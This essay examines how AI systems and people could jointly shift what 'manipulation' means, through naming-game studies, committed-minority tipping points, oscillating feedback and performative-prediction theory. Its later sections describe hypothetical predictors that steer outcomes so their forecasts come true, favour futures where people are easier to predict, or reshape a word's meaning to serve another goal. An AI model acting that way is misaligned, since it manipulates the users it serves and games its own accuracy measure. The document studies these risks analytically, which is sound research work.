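Language models are trained on text about coordination games, so they might agree on a letter because that text describes players doing so. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the game's rules and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice is the best move, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the game's code keeps only the last matched letter after a success, which makes it trivial that a player picks that letter again.

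Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the update rule is a standard part of the game, and that the open question is how a whole population settles on one name when different pairs agree on different names. When they asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. Players following the best strategy against one opponent would keep the first name that worked, which would leave the population divided. Knowing the game also doesn't determine which name to choose, and a model repeating a memorised outcome would not give up a settled name because a few agents kept using another.

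The reply is convincing about which letter wins and how minorities overturn it, but less so about agreement itself, because copies of one model share the same preferences and may have little to negotiate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with 12 small open models. In populations built from five of these models, all of the first 20 interactions matched on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in its own random order, these populations took 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50 or fewer, but they still settled on the same name. So the agents did negotiate to some extent, but much of their agreement came from a shared preference for certain names. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for each player, so list order can't explain their results,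 though shared preferences could explain part of them.

### Larger groups and the role of luck

Running a language model for every move limits experiments to small populations. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word in a pair, such as "tall" and "short", after each of the 1,365 histories it could remember. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes, with 11 word pairs in all.

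Small groups often settled on whichever word got ahead early by chance. In larger groups these accidents averaged out and groups settled on the same word more reliably, until above some size every group that reached agreement chose it. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse their members' preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

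History can still matter in a large population. Every simulated group started with no history, so the result rules out luck only from that starting point. In their equations for very large populations, Flint and colleagues found that both conventions were stable for some models and word pairs. In those cases, a large population that had already settled on the less favoured word would stay there, and by the reasoning about rare mistakes, its size would make it less likely to switch by accident. Large populations with the same start would reach the same result, as the large groups in the shape-naming experiment did, but a different start could lead to a different result.

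### The critical mass among people

Committed minorities can overturn a convention much faster than random mistakes, because their members all keep pushing in the same direction. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large such a minority must be in human groups. They divided 194 participants into ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group agree on a name for a face. They then added confederates who used the same alternative name in every round.

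Minorities of up to 21% failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25% or more succeeded, and those between 25% and 27% converted 72% to 100% of the other players before the experiment ended. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter can be enough because people judge by a limited number of recent encounters. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 partners and chose the name most likely to produce a match. With 15% of players committed, a participant has about a 0.5% chance that at least half of the last 12 partners used the new name. With 25% committed, the chance is about 5%. Anyone who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else, which can lead more people to switch. In the researchers' model, longer memories raise the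 critical mass, but it stays well below half.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% critical mass is not universal. Their participants earned money by matching and had no reason to care which name won, while people outside the experiment may have emotional reasons to keep an established convention. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven language models. It was 20% for two of them and at least 30% for the other five.

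The critical mass also depends on which convention is established and which is challenging it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of a small DeepSeek model and found one pair of words for which a committed group of 3% was enough to replace the first word with the second, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. Once a population is large enough, this share stops changing with its size, unlike the time it takes for random mistakes to change a convention. The researchers also found that a minority can sometimes succeed with fewer members by first moving the population to a third convention, although most intermediate conventions didn't help. For example, campaigners who can't persuade people that all emotional appeals are manipulative might first persuade them that appeals made by machines are.

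### An AI that never changes its usage

A company could permanently fix its AI's interpretation of "manipulation". The AI would then talk with millions of people without ever adopting their usage, much like the confederates in the human experiment. In the naming game, a committed player's influence depends on how often others meet it, so counting the AI as one speaker among a billion could understate its influence. The relevant quantity is the share of the judgments people hear about borderline appeals that come from this AI, which nobody has measured.

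In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) show that the critical mass can depend heavily on the committed agents' positions in a network. They placed 10,000 simulated agents, based on the same four models as the study of group size, in networks where a few agents had many contacts and most had few. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones. The critical mass might be even smaller for a popular AI, which has more contacts than the maximum of 100 in these networks, but that is an extrapolation, especially as the networks contained no people.

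The sharpening loop roughly shows how a fixed AI could act as a committed minority among other AI systems. Suppose the fixed AI calls every borderline appeal manipulation, while the other systems still follow usage. It would need about 6% of the systems' combined influence to move a population from 0.27 into the upper basin. A fixed AI that never calls such appeals manipulation would need about 22% to bring the population down from 0.84. Such small shares can be enough because the fixed AI pushes in every round. The population would not return if the company later withdrew the fixed AI.

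When AI systems follow each other more than they follow usage, the more capable ones may have an advantage. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games that mixed different models from seven families, the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to language models repeating the majority view in their memory, which larger models do more firmly. This is a kind of sharpening, so a firm model could have some of the effect of a committed one even though it can still change its usage.

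The comparison with a committed minority fails if the fixed AI is the only AI, because nothing then exaggerates the majority's usage. In the sharpening loop, usage would settle at 0.84 if the AI always said "manipulation" and at 0.24 if it never did, wherever the population started. The AI's effect is proportional to its influence, with no tipping point. A tipping point would then require people to reinforce each other's usage, as they do when an experimenter pays them to match. They have less reason to do so with value words, because two sisters can disagree for years about whether their mother's letters are manipulative and still understand each other.

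People may also respond differently to an AI than to a confederate. Participants in the human experiment could not tell confederates from ordinary players, but users usually know they are talking to an AI. They might discount its verdicts, treat a thousand identical verdicts as one opinion, or conclude that the word works differently for machines. They might also trust it more than they would a stranger.

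An AI that defers to usage changes its verdicts as usage changes, so it can help a committed minority move a word's meaning. Suppose again that a population is at 0.27 and that the AI follows and sharpens its usage. If about 4.4% of people began to call every borderline appeal manipulation and never wavered, the AI would pick up and amplify their verdicts until the population reached the upper basin. If the AI had instead kept the verdicts it gave at 0.27, the same people would have raised usage only to 0.30.

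## Oscillation and divergence when AI influence is strong

Most of the loops described so far settle on a stable meaning if left undisturbed, though which meaning depends on history. When AI influence is stronger, usage may never settle. It can swing between a strict and a lenient meaning of "manipulation", move to an extreme, or change too irregularly to forecast.

### When people react against the AI

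People sometimes react against an AI's usage instead of copying it. Suppose a companion app treats emotional appeals as harmless and makes them constantly. Its users tire of hearing how lonely it will be without them and start to call such appeals manipulation. The developers notice, so the next version makes hardly any. Once the irritation has passed, people again consider most of these appeals harmless, and the version after that reflects this. Influence strength, β, is negative here because a lenient AI makes people's usage stricter and a strict AI makes it more lenient.

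Other predictions defeat themselves in a similar way. Hardt mentions traffic forecasts, which can send so many drivers to the recommended route that they jam it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will probably be readmitted to the hospital. The hospital responds by arranging follow-up care, and the patient stays well. A new model fitted to such cases might rate these patients as low risk. If the hospital then stopped the follow-up care, the patients would start coming back.

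Let x again be the share of borderline emotional appeals that people call manipulation, and suppose that an evenly divided public and its AI follow the rule

x′ = 0.5 + β(x − 0.5).

If usage starts at 0.6 and β = −0.8, it goes to 0.42, 0.56 and 0.45 in the next three rounds. Each swing is a fifth smaller than the last, so usage settles at 0.5. With the same start and β = −1.2, usage goes to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.33, and each swing is a fifth larger than the last. Usage reaches the limit of 0 in the ninth round, then alternates between 0 and 1.

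The fixed point at 0.5 exists in both cases. An AI that started at exactly 0.5 would have a self-confirming interpretation even with β = −1.2, but the smallest disturbance would set off growing swings. There is no second fixed point, because a downward-sloping response curve can cross the diagonal only once. If people react against the AI in this way, usage has only one possible resting point, so history affects only whether a given year falls in a strict or lenient phase.

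With a sharpening AI, which exaggerates the majority's usage, the swings can start even when people react less strongly against it. For example, if the AI described earlier that cubes the odds has 60% of the influence on an evenly divided public, and people lean towards the opposite of its verdicts, usage goes from 0.60 to 0.34, 0.73, 0.23 and 0.78, and ends up alternating between 0.21 and 0.79. If people copied the AI instead, these would be the two stable fixed points, so two countries could settle on different meanings. A country that reacts against the AI would keep switching between those meanings.

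### Corrections that arrive too late

In the cases so far, the AI has always had current data on how people use a word. Real developers collect ratings, train a model and release it months later, when the ratings may be out of date.

Suppose that half of each round's usage carries over from the last round by habit, and the other half follows the rule above. Habit steadies the loop, which settles for any β between −3 and 1 if the AI's information is current. If the information is one round old, the lower limit is −2, and if it is two rounds old, the limit is about −1.56. With very long delays the limit approaches −1, so habit has almost no steadying effect.

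For example, suppose β = −1.8 and usage has been at 0.6 for some time. With an up-to-date AI, usage goes to 0.46, 0.52 and 0.49 and soon settles. With an AI that is two rounds behind, it falls to about 0.36 by the third round, climbs to 0.67 by the sixth and drops to 0.31 by the tenth, with each swing larger than the one before. The developers are always responding to outdated usage. They train a strict model because people were calling many appeals manipulation, but by the time they release it, people have already become less strict, and the model makes them even less so.

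A delay doesn't cause cycles in this model when people copy the AI. As long as β is between 0 and 1, the loop still settles, only more slowly.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting oscillations in complex networks with delayed feedback*, found that oscillations start once a network's complexity and delay pass critical thresholds, and that they start at shorter delays in better-connected networks. They confirmed this on a programmable electronic circuit. If the result carried over to people, a public that talks constantly to the same few AI systems might start to oscillate at shorter delays than a more scattered public would, but nobody has tested this.

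### Influence above 1

Positive influence (β) above 1 causes a different problem. In Hardt's linear model, the next AI model equals α times the stable signal plus β times the current AI model. Suppose a positive score means that an appeal is manipulative and a negative score means that it is harmless. If people's independent view of a charity's sad photograph gives a stable signal of 1, with α = 0.1 and β = 1.2, an AI's score that starts at 0 goes to 0.10, 0.22, 0.36 and 0.54, and keeps rising without limit.

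The formula still gives a fixed point, 0.1 / (1 − 1.2) = −0.5, but its sign is opposite to that of the stable signal. At −0.5 the AI calls the photograph harmless, although people on their own would call it manipulative. The score stays there only because the AI's contribution of −0.6 and the signal's contribution of 0.1 add up to −0.5. If the AI's first estimate is above −0.5, the score rises without limit, and if it is below −0.5, the score falls without limit. At β = 1 there is no fixed point, and the score rises by 0.1 every round.

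Real usage can't go below 0% or above 100%, so divergence can't continue indefinitely. The sharpening loop, for example, moves away from the midpoint but stops at 0.21 or 0.79. With an AI that doesn't sharpen, β above 1 would mean that people overshoot it, so an AI that became slightly stricter would make the public even stricter than the AI. Nobody has measured β for a value word, but the persuasion experiments described earlier give little reason to expect overshooting.

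Developers can reduce the effect of strong influence by regularization, which here means adding a penalty for large predictions to the error that training minimises. A penalty of δ times the square of the prediction divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Hardt shows that the loop then settles whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the photograph's score settles at 0.1 / (1.5 − 1.2) = 0.33, which has the right sign. The same penalty makes the loop settle when the public reacts against the AI, because it turns an influence of −1.2 into an effective −0.8.

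However, the resting point now depends on a number the developers chose. Hardt notes that δ = 2β is always enough when influence is positive. For the photograph, that gives δ = 2.4 and a score that settles at about 0.05 instead of 0.33. The photograph counts as manipulative at either score, but developers need to know how manipulative it is to decide whether the AI may show it. The penalty also doesn't remove differences in influence between cases. If people on their own would judge the photograph and a letter alike, but the AI has an influence of 1.2 on verdicts about photographs and 0.5 on verdicts about letters, then with δ = 0.5 the photograph still ends up with more than three times the letter's score.

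Gradual updating is another possible remedy, but it works only against swings. Suppose each new version moves only halfway from the old interpretation to the one that fits the new data. With β = −1.2, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −0.1, so the swings vanish almost at once. With β = 1.2, each round multiplies it by 1.1 instead of 1.2, so the divergence slows but doesn't stop.

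Regular swings can also come from outside the loop. People might call more appeals "manipulation" every December, when charities send out their letters, or before every election. Hardt proves that if such outside influences repeat on a schedule and the loop is a contraction, it settles into the same repeating path from any starting point. Suppose the AI has half of the influence and independent usage alternates between 0.6 and 0.4. Usage then ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47 wherever it began, so the AI makes the swings smaller. A cycle that follows the calendar is therefore not evidence of strong AI influence.

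### Several learners and chaos

Strong negative influence can also produce movement that never settles into a pattern. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several learners that all predict the same outcome and push it away from their predictions. For the word "manipulative", the learners could be different companies' AI systems that predict how manipulative the public will find an appeal, based on how strongly it plays on feelings and how much the speaker stands to gain.

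In their model, each learner multiplies the features by nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Each prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to the prediction's size, and the total influence L is the sum of the learners' influences. Each learner reduces its squared error by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the more that weight adds to the error, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A higher learning rate η makes these weight changes larger.

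As long as no feature duplicates others, there is exactly one stable point, which is also where the learners' total error is lowest. Piliouras and Yu proved that the learners reach it if their learning rates are small enough, apart from some special cases that the theorem excludes. They also proved that for any learning rate, however small, the loop becomes chaotic once the total influence is large enough. Chaotic here means that there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other but never stay close.

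In one of their simulations, the stable point puts a weight of 0.7 on the first feature, but with L = 14 and η = 0.05 the weight never settles there. Running their equation from starting weights of 0.200 and 0.201 gives nearly the same path for about a dozen rounds, but by round 21 one weight is at about 0.7 and the other at about 0.3. Lowering η to 0.03 makes the stable point attract nearby paths again. Two companies whose first surveys differed by a tenth of a percentage point could be using quite different theories of manipulation within a few years, even if their methods and users were the same.

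A single learner with enough influence can produce the chaos, so it doesn't depend on competition between learners. Piliouras and Yu's proof gives all the learners the same learning rate and starting weights, so they update identically. Additional companies matter because they add to the total influence.

The theorem covers only the case of two features that don't overlap too much, and it shows that chaotic starting points exist, but not that they are common. It also requires the outcome to move against the predictions, so it doesn't apply to a public that copies its AI systems. Still, it shows that having only one fixed point doesn't guarantee a predictable outcome.

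### What "divergence" can mean

If someone says that the meaning of "manipulation" is diverging, they could mean that usage never settles, that communities settle on different meanings, or that the AI's usage is separating from people's. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, usage in two countries could stay at 0.2 and 0.8 for decades, while each country's AI matches its own population exactly.

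Researchers would test whether usage settles by showing people the same set of appeals after every new version of the AI. In the linear model, three readings are enough to estimate β. Hardt shows that, without a penalty, the second change in the model divided by the first equals β, and in the linear model the same ratio for usage also equals β. If x goes from 0.600 to 0.380 to 0.644, the changes are −0.220 and 0.264, so β is −1.2 and the swings will grow. Three readings are not enough if something else changes between them, such as a scandal about charity letters.

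Communities that are splitting would start with similar shares and move further apart after adopting AI. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) shows what this might look like for vocabulary. It used 3.8 million answers from 170 question-and-answer sites to track 56 words that language models overuse. Before ChatGPT, the sites differed in how often people revised an answer within 30 days of posting it. Relative to ordinary words of similar frequency, the 56 words later became about 29% more common on the third of sites with the least editing, but no more common on the third with the most.

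Deletions by editors don't explain the pattern, because it also appeared in answers that nobody had edited. The less-edited sites may have had more users who pasted in chatbot text, which Liu could not observe. In that case the sites differ in how much AI text they contain, and their members may use words much as before. Evidence of a split over "manipulation" would have to come from what people on different sites say about the same appeal.

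If an AI were diverging from its users, its verdicts on a fixed set of appeals would move further from theirs with every version. A constant gap, such as the one at the sharpening loop's upper fixed point, would not be a sign of divergence. Developers could miss a growing gap if they compared the AI's verdicts with those of people who had already seen its labels, since those people tend to accept the labels.

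### The rise and fall of "delve"

The rise and fall of some AI vocabulary in scientific papers might look like the start of a cycle. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They grouped common English words into 14,484 word forms, so that "delve" and "delves" count as one, and tested each for a change of trend after 2022. Of these forms, 796 surged, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. One of the 71 was "delve", which was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. The changes were largest in computer science and almost absent in mathematics.

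Use of "delve" rose and fell once, but in a cycle it would rise again. The same curve would appear if one generation of models overused the word and the next didn't, or if people overreacted once and then settled, as they do when β is −0.8. The data have one reading a year and only three after 2022, too few to show more than one reversal.

Bekkerman and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the fall, new models and growing public awareness of careless AI writing. If writers dropped "delve" because it had become known as an AI word, they were reacting against the AI, and β for that word was negative. If newer models stopped using it, the word's use in papers rose and fell with the models' use of it, and β was positive throughout. Models may also have written some of the text.

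Timing supports avoidance. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025), "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints after March and April 2024, about when researchers publicly identified them as words that language models favour. But avoidance doesn't easily explain what happened to "underscore". Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, studied 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found these rates per 10,000 words:

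| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Researchers had also named "underscore" as an AI word, so writers trying to hide their use of AI should have dropped both words. New models that still overused "underscore" but no longer overused "delve" would explain the difference. Writers may also have avoided only "delve" because it became more notorious. Comparing the papers with each model version's output would help to decide between these explanations. If a model still overused "delve" when the papers stopped using it, writers must have been avoiding it or editing it out.

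People may be slower to give up a value word than a word like "delve" just because an AI overuses it. A writer can replace "delve" with "look into" without losing anything, but someone who thinks a letter is manipulative has fewer other words for saying so.

### Concepts that widen as their instances become rarer

An AI can change what people mean by a value word, without saying anything about the word, by changing how often they come across examples. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers had warned them about the change or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

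The same happened with moral judgments. In another of their studies, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Suppose an AI stops making emotional appeals because people call many of them manipulation. People then meet fewer clear cases, and may start to count milder remarks as manipulation, such as the one about telling a daughter of a missed screening. The AI follows this usage and avoids those remarks too, so people are left with still milder examples. Usage could drift a long way, although each step would look like a faithful response to what people say. It could also drift in the other direction, if an AI made more and more appeals and people came to reserve the word "manipulation" for the worst of them. Either way influence is positive, because a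 stricter AI makes people stricter. Salesmen, advertisers and relatives would slow the drift, since they would still supply clear cases whatever the AI did.

The effect can reverse when people learn whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback. As blue dots became rarer, people without feedback again called more of the ambiguous dots blue, but people with feedback called fewer blue. A likely reason is that people without feedback notice how often they are saying "not blue" and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are calling a dot blue when it isn't.

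If people got feedback of this kind about manipulation, the drift could correct itself. An AI that avoided emotional appeals would make clear cases rare, so people would become more reluctant to use the word and usage would become more lenient again. But the experimenters could give feedback because they had decided in advance which dots were blue. Nobody has that authority over "manipulation", so the experiments without feedback are probably the closer match. Users might ask the AI whether they were right, but it would answer from its own interpretation of the word.

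Changes in prevalence might also lead an AI and its users to apply a word differently. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) trained a small neural network on a task like the dot task. It erred in the opposite direction from people, favouring whichever category had become more common. When one category was rare in the test data, the network recognised only 61% of that category's members but practically all of the other's. They point out that models trained for accuracy generally lean towards the majority category because it is the safer guess. As clear cases of manipulation became rarer, people might therefore apply the word more broadly while such a model applied it more narrowly.

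This is weak evidence about current AI systems, since the network was tiny and had not been trained on language. The human effect may not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which it appeared when people judged women's bodies but not men's. If developers kept retraining an AI on people's latest judgments, it would also learn the wider meaning, so a gap of this kind might open whenever manipulation became rarer and close at the next retraining.

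## What happens when the AI foresees its effect on usage

An AI can follow usage without knowing that it also changes usage. A more capable AI might predict how each interpretation of "manipulation" it could adopt would affect what people later call manipulation, and then choose among the outcomes.

The earlier sharpening loop has stable fixed points at 0.27 and 0.84. In a country where people call 27% of borderline emotional appeals manipulation, an AI that follows usage keeps the share at 27%. An AI that acts as if the share were already 84% withholds nearly all of these appeals, and in the next round people call 84% of them manipulation. The same AI would keep a country that started at 84% where it was. Both countries then end up with the same meaning, because the outcome depends on the AI's rule for choosing rather than on their history.

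Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about how to choose such a rule. A company is building a machine that forecasts everything from the weather to politics. An intern tells the founder that because people will act on its forecasts, more than one forecast could come true, and the machine will need a way to choose. The founder suggests picking at random. The intern replies that the choice could make nations rise or fall, and wants to teach the machine human values so that it picks the best future. The founder thinks the public would never trust a machine with built-in values, and decides that it will give the answer with the smallest expected error.

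Under this rule, the machine would favour futures in which people are easier to predict, because its expected error is smaller in them. Nobody at the company wanted this effect, and the founder considers the rule objective.

### Reaching a fixed point without looking for one

A predictor might never compare self-fulfilling answers in this way. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) suggested that it could model itself as just another object in the world, without recognizing that object as itself. But Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), argues that such a machine could still reach a fixed point through repeated use.

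Suppose an AI's operators keep asking it the same question. Each time, the AI predicts how people will respond to its last answer and revises that answer, until the answers stop changing. In the sharpening loop, an AI that first answered 0.60 would end at 0.84, and one that first answered 0.40 would end at 0.27, even if nobody intended either result. Two predictors with no information about themselves could do the same if each received the other's forecasts.

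Maxwell credits Demski with the point that the machine may foresee this process and give the final answer at once. This saves time, but the starting point still matters, because an AI that works through the sequence internally from 0.40 also arrives at 0.27. Foresight removes this dependence only if the AI compares the fixed points with each other.

Even an arbitrary forecast can become more accurate because people adapt to it. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI repeatedly predicted whether people would take one box or two. Its accuracy rose significantly when it always predicted two, and stayed about the same when it always predicted one. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy could mistake the change in people's choices for an improvement in the AI's ability to predict them.

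Whether an AI learns to exploit its influence depends partly on its training. If developers score it on outcomes that its own forecasts affected, training favours versions that make their forecasts come true. If they train it only on past data that it could not have affected, and then stop training, it gets no reward for influencing outcomes.

### What a reward for accuracy favours

Developers can reward forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters who can't influence the outcome do best by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. One strictly proper rule penalises the squared error. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the next person calls an appeal "manipulation". The expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6, and 0.28 for a forecast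 of 0.8.

The calculation changes if the forecast affects the outcome. Let p be the share of verdicts that the AI forecasts will be "manipulation", and f(p) the actual share after it has acted on this forecast. Its expected squared error is

f(p) × (1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)².

The first part is larger the more evenly people are split, and the second is larger the further the forecast is from p. At a fixed point the forecast is exact, so only the first part, p(1 − p), remains. It is about 0.20 when p is 0.27 and 0.13 when p is 0.84. Of these two meanings, an AI that minimises squared error therefore chooses the one at 0.84 because people agree more there, even though nobody has judged it to be the better meaning.

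*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-fulfilling forecast (a fixed point) that lies between two others never scores best. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-fulfilling. The 60% forecast can't score best, but the other two tie with an expected squared error of 0.09. Rewarding the AI for accuracy on this measure would therefore give it no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run less likely.

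The best-scoring forecast may not be a fixed point at all. If the AI moves its forecast slightly away from a fixed point, the miss is small and its square is tiny. But the move also shifts what people do, and if it shifts them towards agreement, the AI gains more than it loses. This can happen even when the loop has only one fixed point. With a faithful AI, which doesn't exaggerate the majority, and independent usage of 0.6, the only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.60:

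| AI's share of influence | Self-fulfilling forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

In the last row, the AI forecasts that everyone will call these appeals manipulation. This forecast is wrong about one verdict in six, but its expected error is 0.16, lower than the self-fulfilling forecast's 0.24. Retraining this loop without foresight would bring usage to 0.60 from any starting point, so foresight makes the result worse here.

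The main theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues is that this is the normal case. For a yes-or-no forecast, it has these conditions:

- The scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable.
- The response f is a random function that is twice continuously differentiable.
- At each forecast, the value and slope of f have a joint probability density, and one upper bound holds for all these densities.

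Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-fulfilling and best-scoring. The density condition means that no exact combination of value and slope has positive probability, which rules out, for example, a world where the AI often has exactly zero influence.

The theorem doesn't imply that the gap is large. Under squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the outcome is at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the table's second row, that limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap between the forecast of 0.80 and the outcome of 0.68. In the sharpening loop, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.86, and people then call 84% of the appeals manipulation. The AI has little influence left to exploit there because its verdicts are already almost unanimous. The analysis assumes that the AI knows how people will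 respond.

For yes-or-no forecasts, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. But such a rule still favours either the highest fixed point or the lowest, so designers would be choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether "manipulation" ends up at 0.84 or 0.27. The rule would also make accuracy exponentially more important for some forecasts than for others. With three or more possible outcomes, as when people can also answer "it depends", Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point for every response of a given strength.

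Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that avoid the problem, including ordinary retraining, in which developers fit each new forecast to people's response to the last one. The AI then has no incentive to prefer one fixed point to another, so which one it reaches depends on details such as where it started. They think this could be safer, because the AI isn't choosing among fixed points to serve a goal. For a value word, it would also mean that the meaning people and the AI settle on again depends on how the word was used before.

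Developers could instead ask for conditional forecasts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever many Covid-19 cases are forecast. A forecast of many cases then prevents them, and a forecast of few lets the virus spread. A forecaster can still correctly say that cases will be high without distancing and low with it. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules generally don't reward correct conditional forecasts either, and propose other ways to score them.

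An AI could similarly forecast how people would use "manipulation" under each interpretation. For the forecasts to be accurate, they would have to affect usage only through the interpretation that somebody then adopts. If newspapers published the forecasts, people might change their usage just from reading them. Somebody would still have to choose the interpretation.

### Choosing a belief by preference

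*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes fixed-point decision theory, in which the agent makes this choice openly. Demski attributes much of the theory to Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with a view of what would happen if it held each possible belief. Among the beliefs that would be correct once held, it adopts the one with the best expected results. In the Harry Potter books, for example, people can walk through a wall to a railway platform only if they believe they can. Expecting to get through and expecting to hit the wall would both prove correct, so someone who wants to catch the train should expect to get through.

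It is unclear which future an AI that defers to usage should prefer. Suppose its goal is to avoid whatever people call manipulation. At 0.27, most people consider the borderline appeals acceptable, and the AI makes nearly all of them. At 0.84, most people call them manipulation, and the AI makes almost none. In each future it hardly manipulates anyone by the majority's standards, so its goal gives it little reason to choose one over the other.

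Today's standards would sometimes be enough to decide which outcome the AI should aim for. If 60% of people now call these appeals manipulation, the AI should aim for 0.84, where it avoids them. If only 40% do, the majority sees nothing wrong with the appeals, and without them the man in the earlier example might miss his cancer screening. But an AI that judges every future by today's standards no longer follows usage as it changes.

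The AI could also choose how to use the word "manipulation" based on a goal defined without that concept, such as getting more people screened for cancer. It would then be changing the word's meaning to serve another purpose, and people who found out might reasonably call that manipulation.

The agent also has trouble learning which fixed points exist, because it sees only what happens under the belief it adopted. Suppose an AI at 0.84 wrongly assumes that usage would return to 0.84 from anywhere. As long as it stays there, its forecasts come true, and it never finds out that 0.27 was possible. Demski thinks an agent may be able to learn the fixed points that people's reactions return it to, but probably not those they push it away from.

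In Demski's example, a news network reports honest forecasts of bank runs. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, it picks the one with the fewest runs. But about 5% more runs happen than it forecasts, so it keeps correcting its forecasts upwards, which causes more runs. Its executives consider cutting every forecast by 10%, but viewers could learn to add the 10% back. An AI that tried to keep usage near the unstable point at 0.45 would have similar trouble, because each honest correction would move usage further from that point.

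### Where the choice could stop

Suppose designers tell the AI to choose the fairest meaning of "manipulation". If "fair" also follows usage and has several self-confirming meanings, the AI needs a rule for choosing among those too. If that rule is to take the most reasonable one, the same problem arises with "reasonable". Demski mentions a related regress, in which the world reacts to the agent's whole view of how the world reacts to it. People might also react to the selection rule. If campaigners learned that the AI picks the meaning people agree on most, they would have a reason to fake agreement.

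The regress stops if designers base the choice on something later usage can't change, such as usage at a set date, a mechanical tie-breaking rule or a public vote.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the tie-breaking rule outside the part of the system that makes predictions. Developers would train the predictor without any reward for the effects of its forecasts. Separate code would then choose among self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. That criterion makes sense for a bank run, but if the question is what counts as harm, it could favour the usage under which the fewest things count as harm.

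Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries that a capable system could exploit any freedom to choose its answer, for instance to make the world easier to predict. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of values that a rule fixes in advance. In a simple version, the AI starts from what would happen if it gave no answer, follows the predicted reactions until they reach a fixed point, and reports the whole interval from the starting value to the fixed point. For the sharpening loop, where usage would be 0.60 without the AI, this gives 0.60 to 0.84. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives 0.27 to 0.84. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so designers would have to choose.

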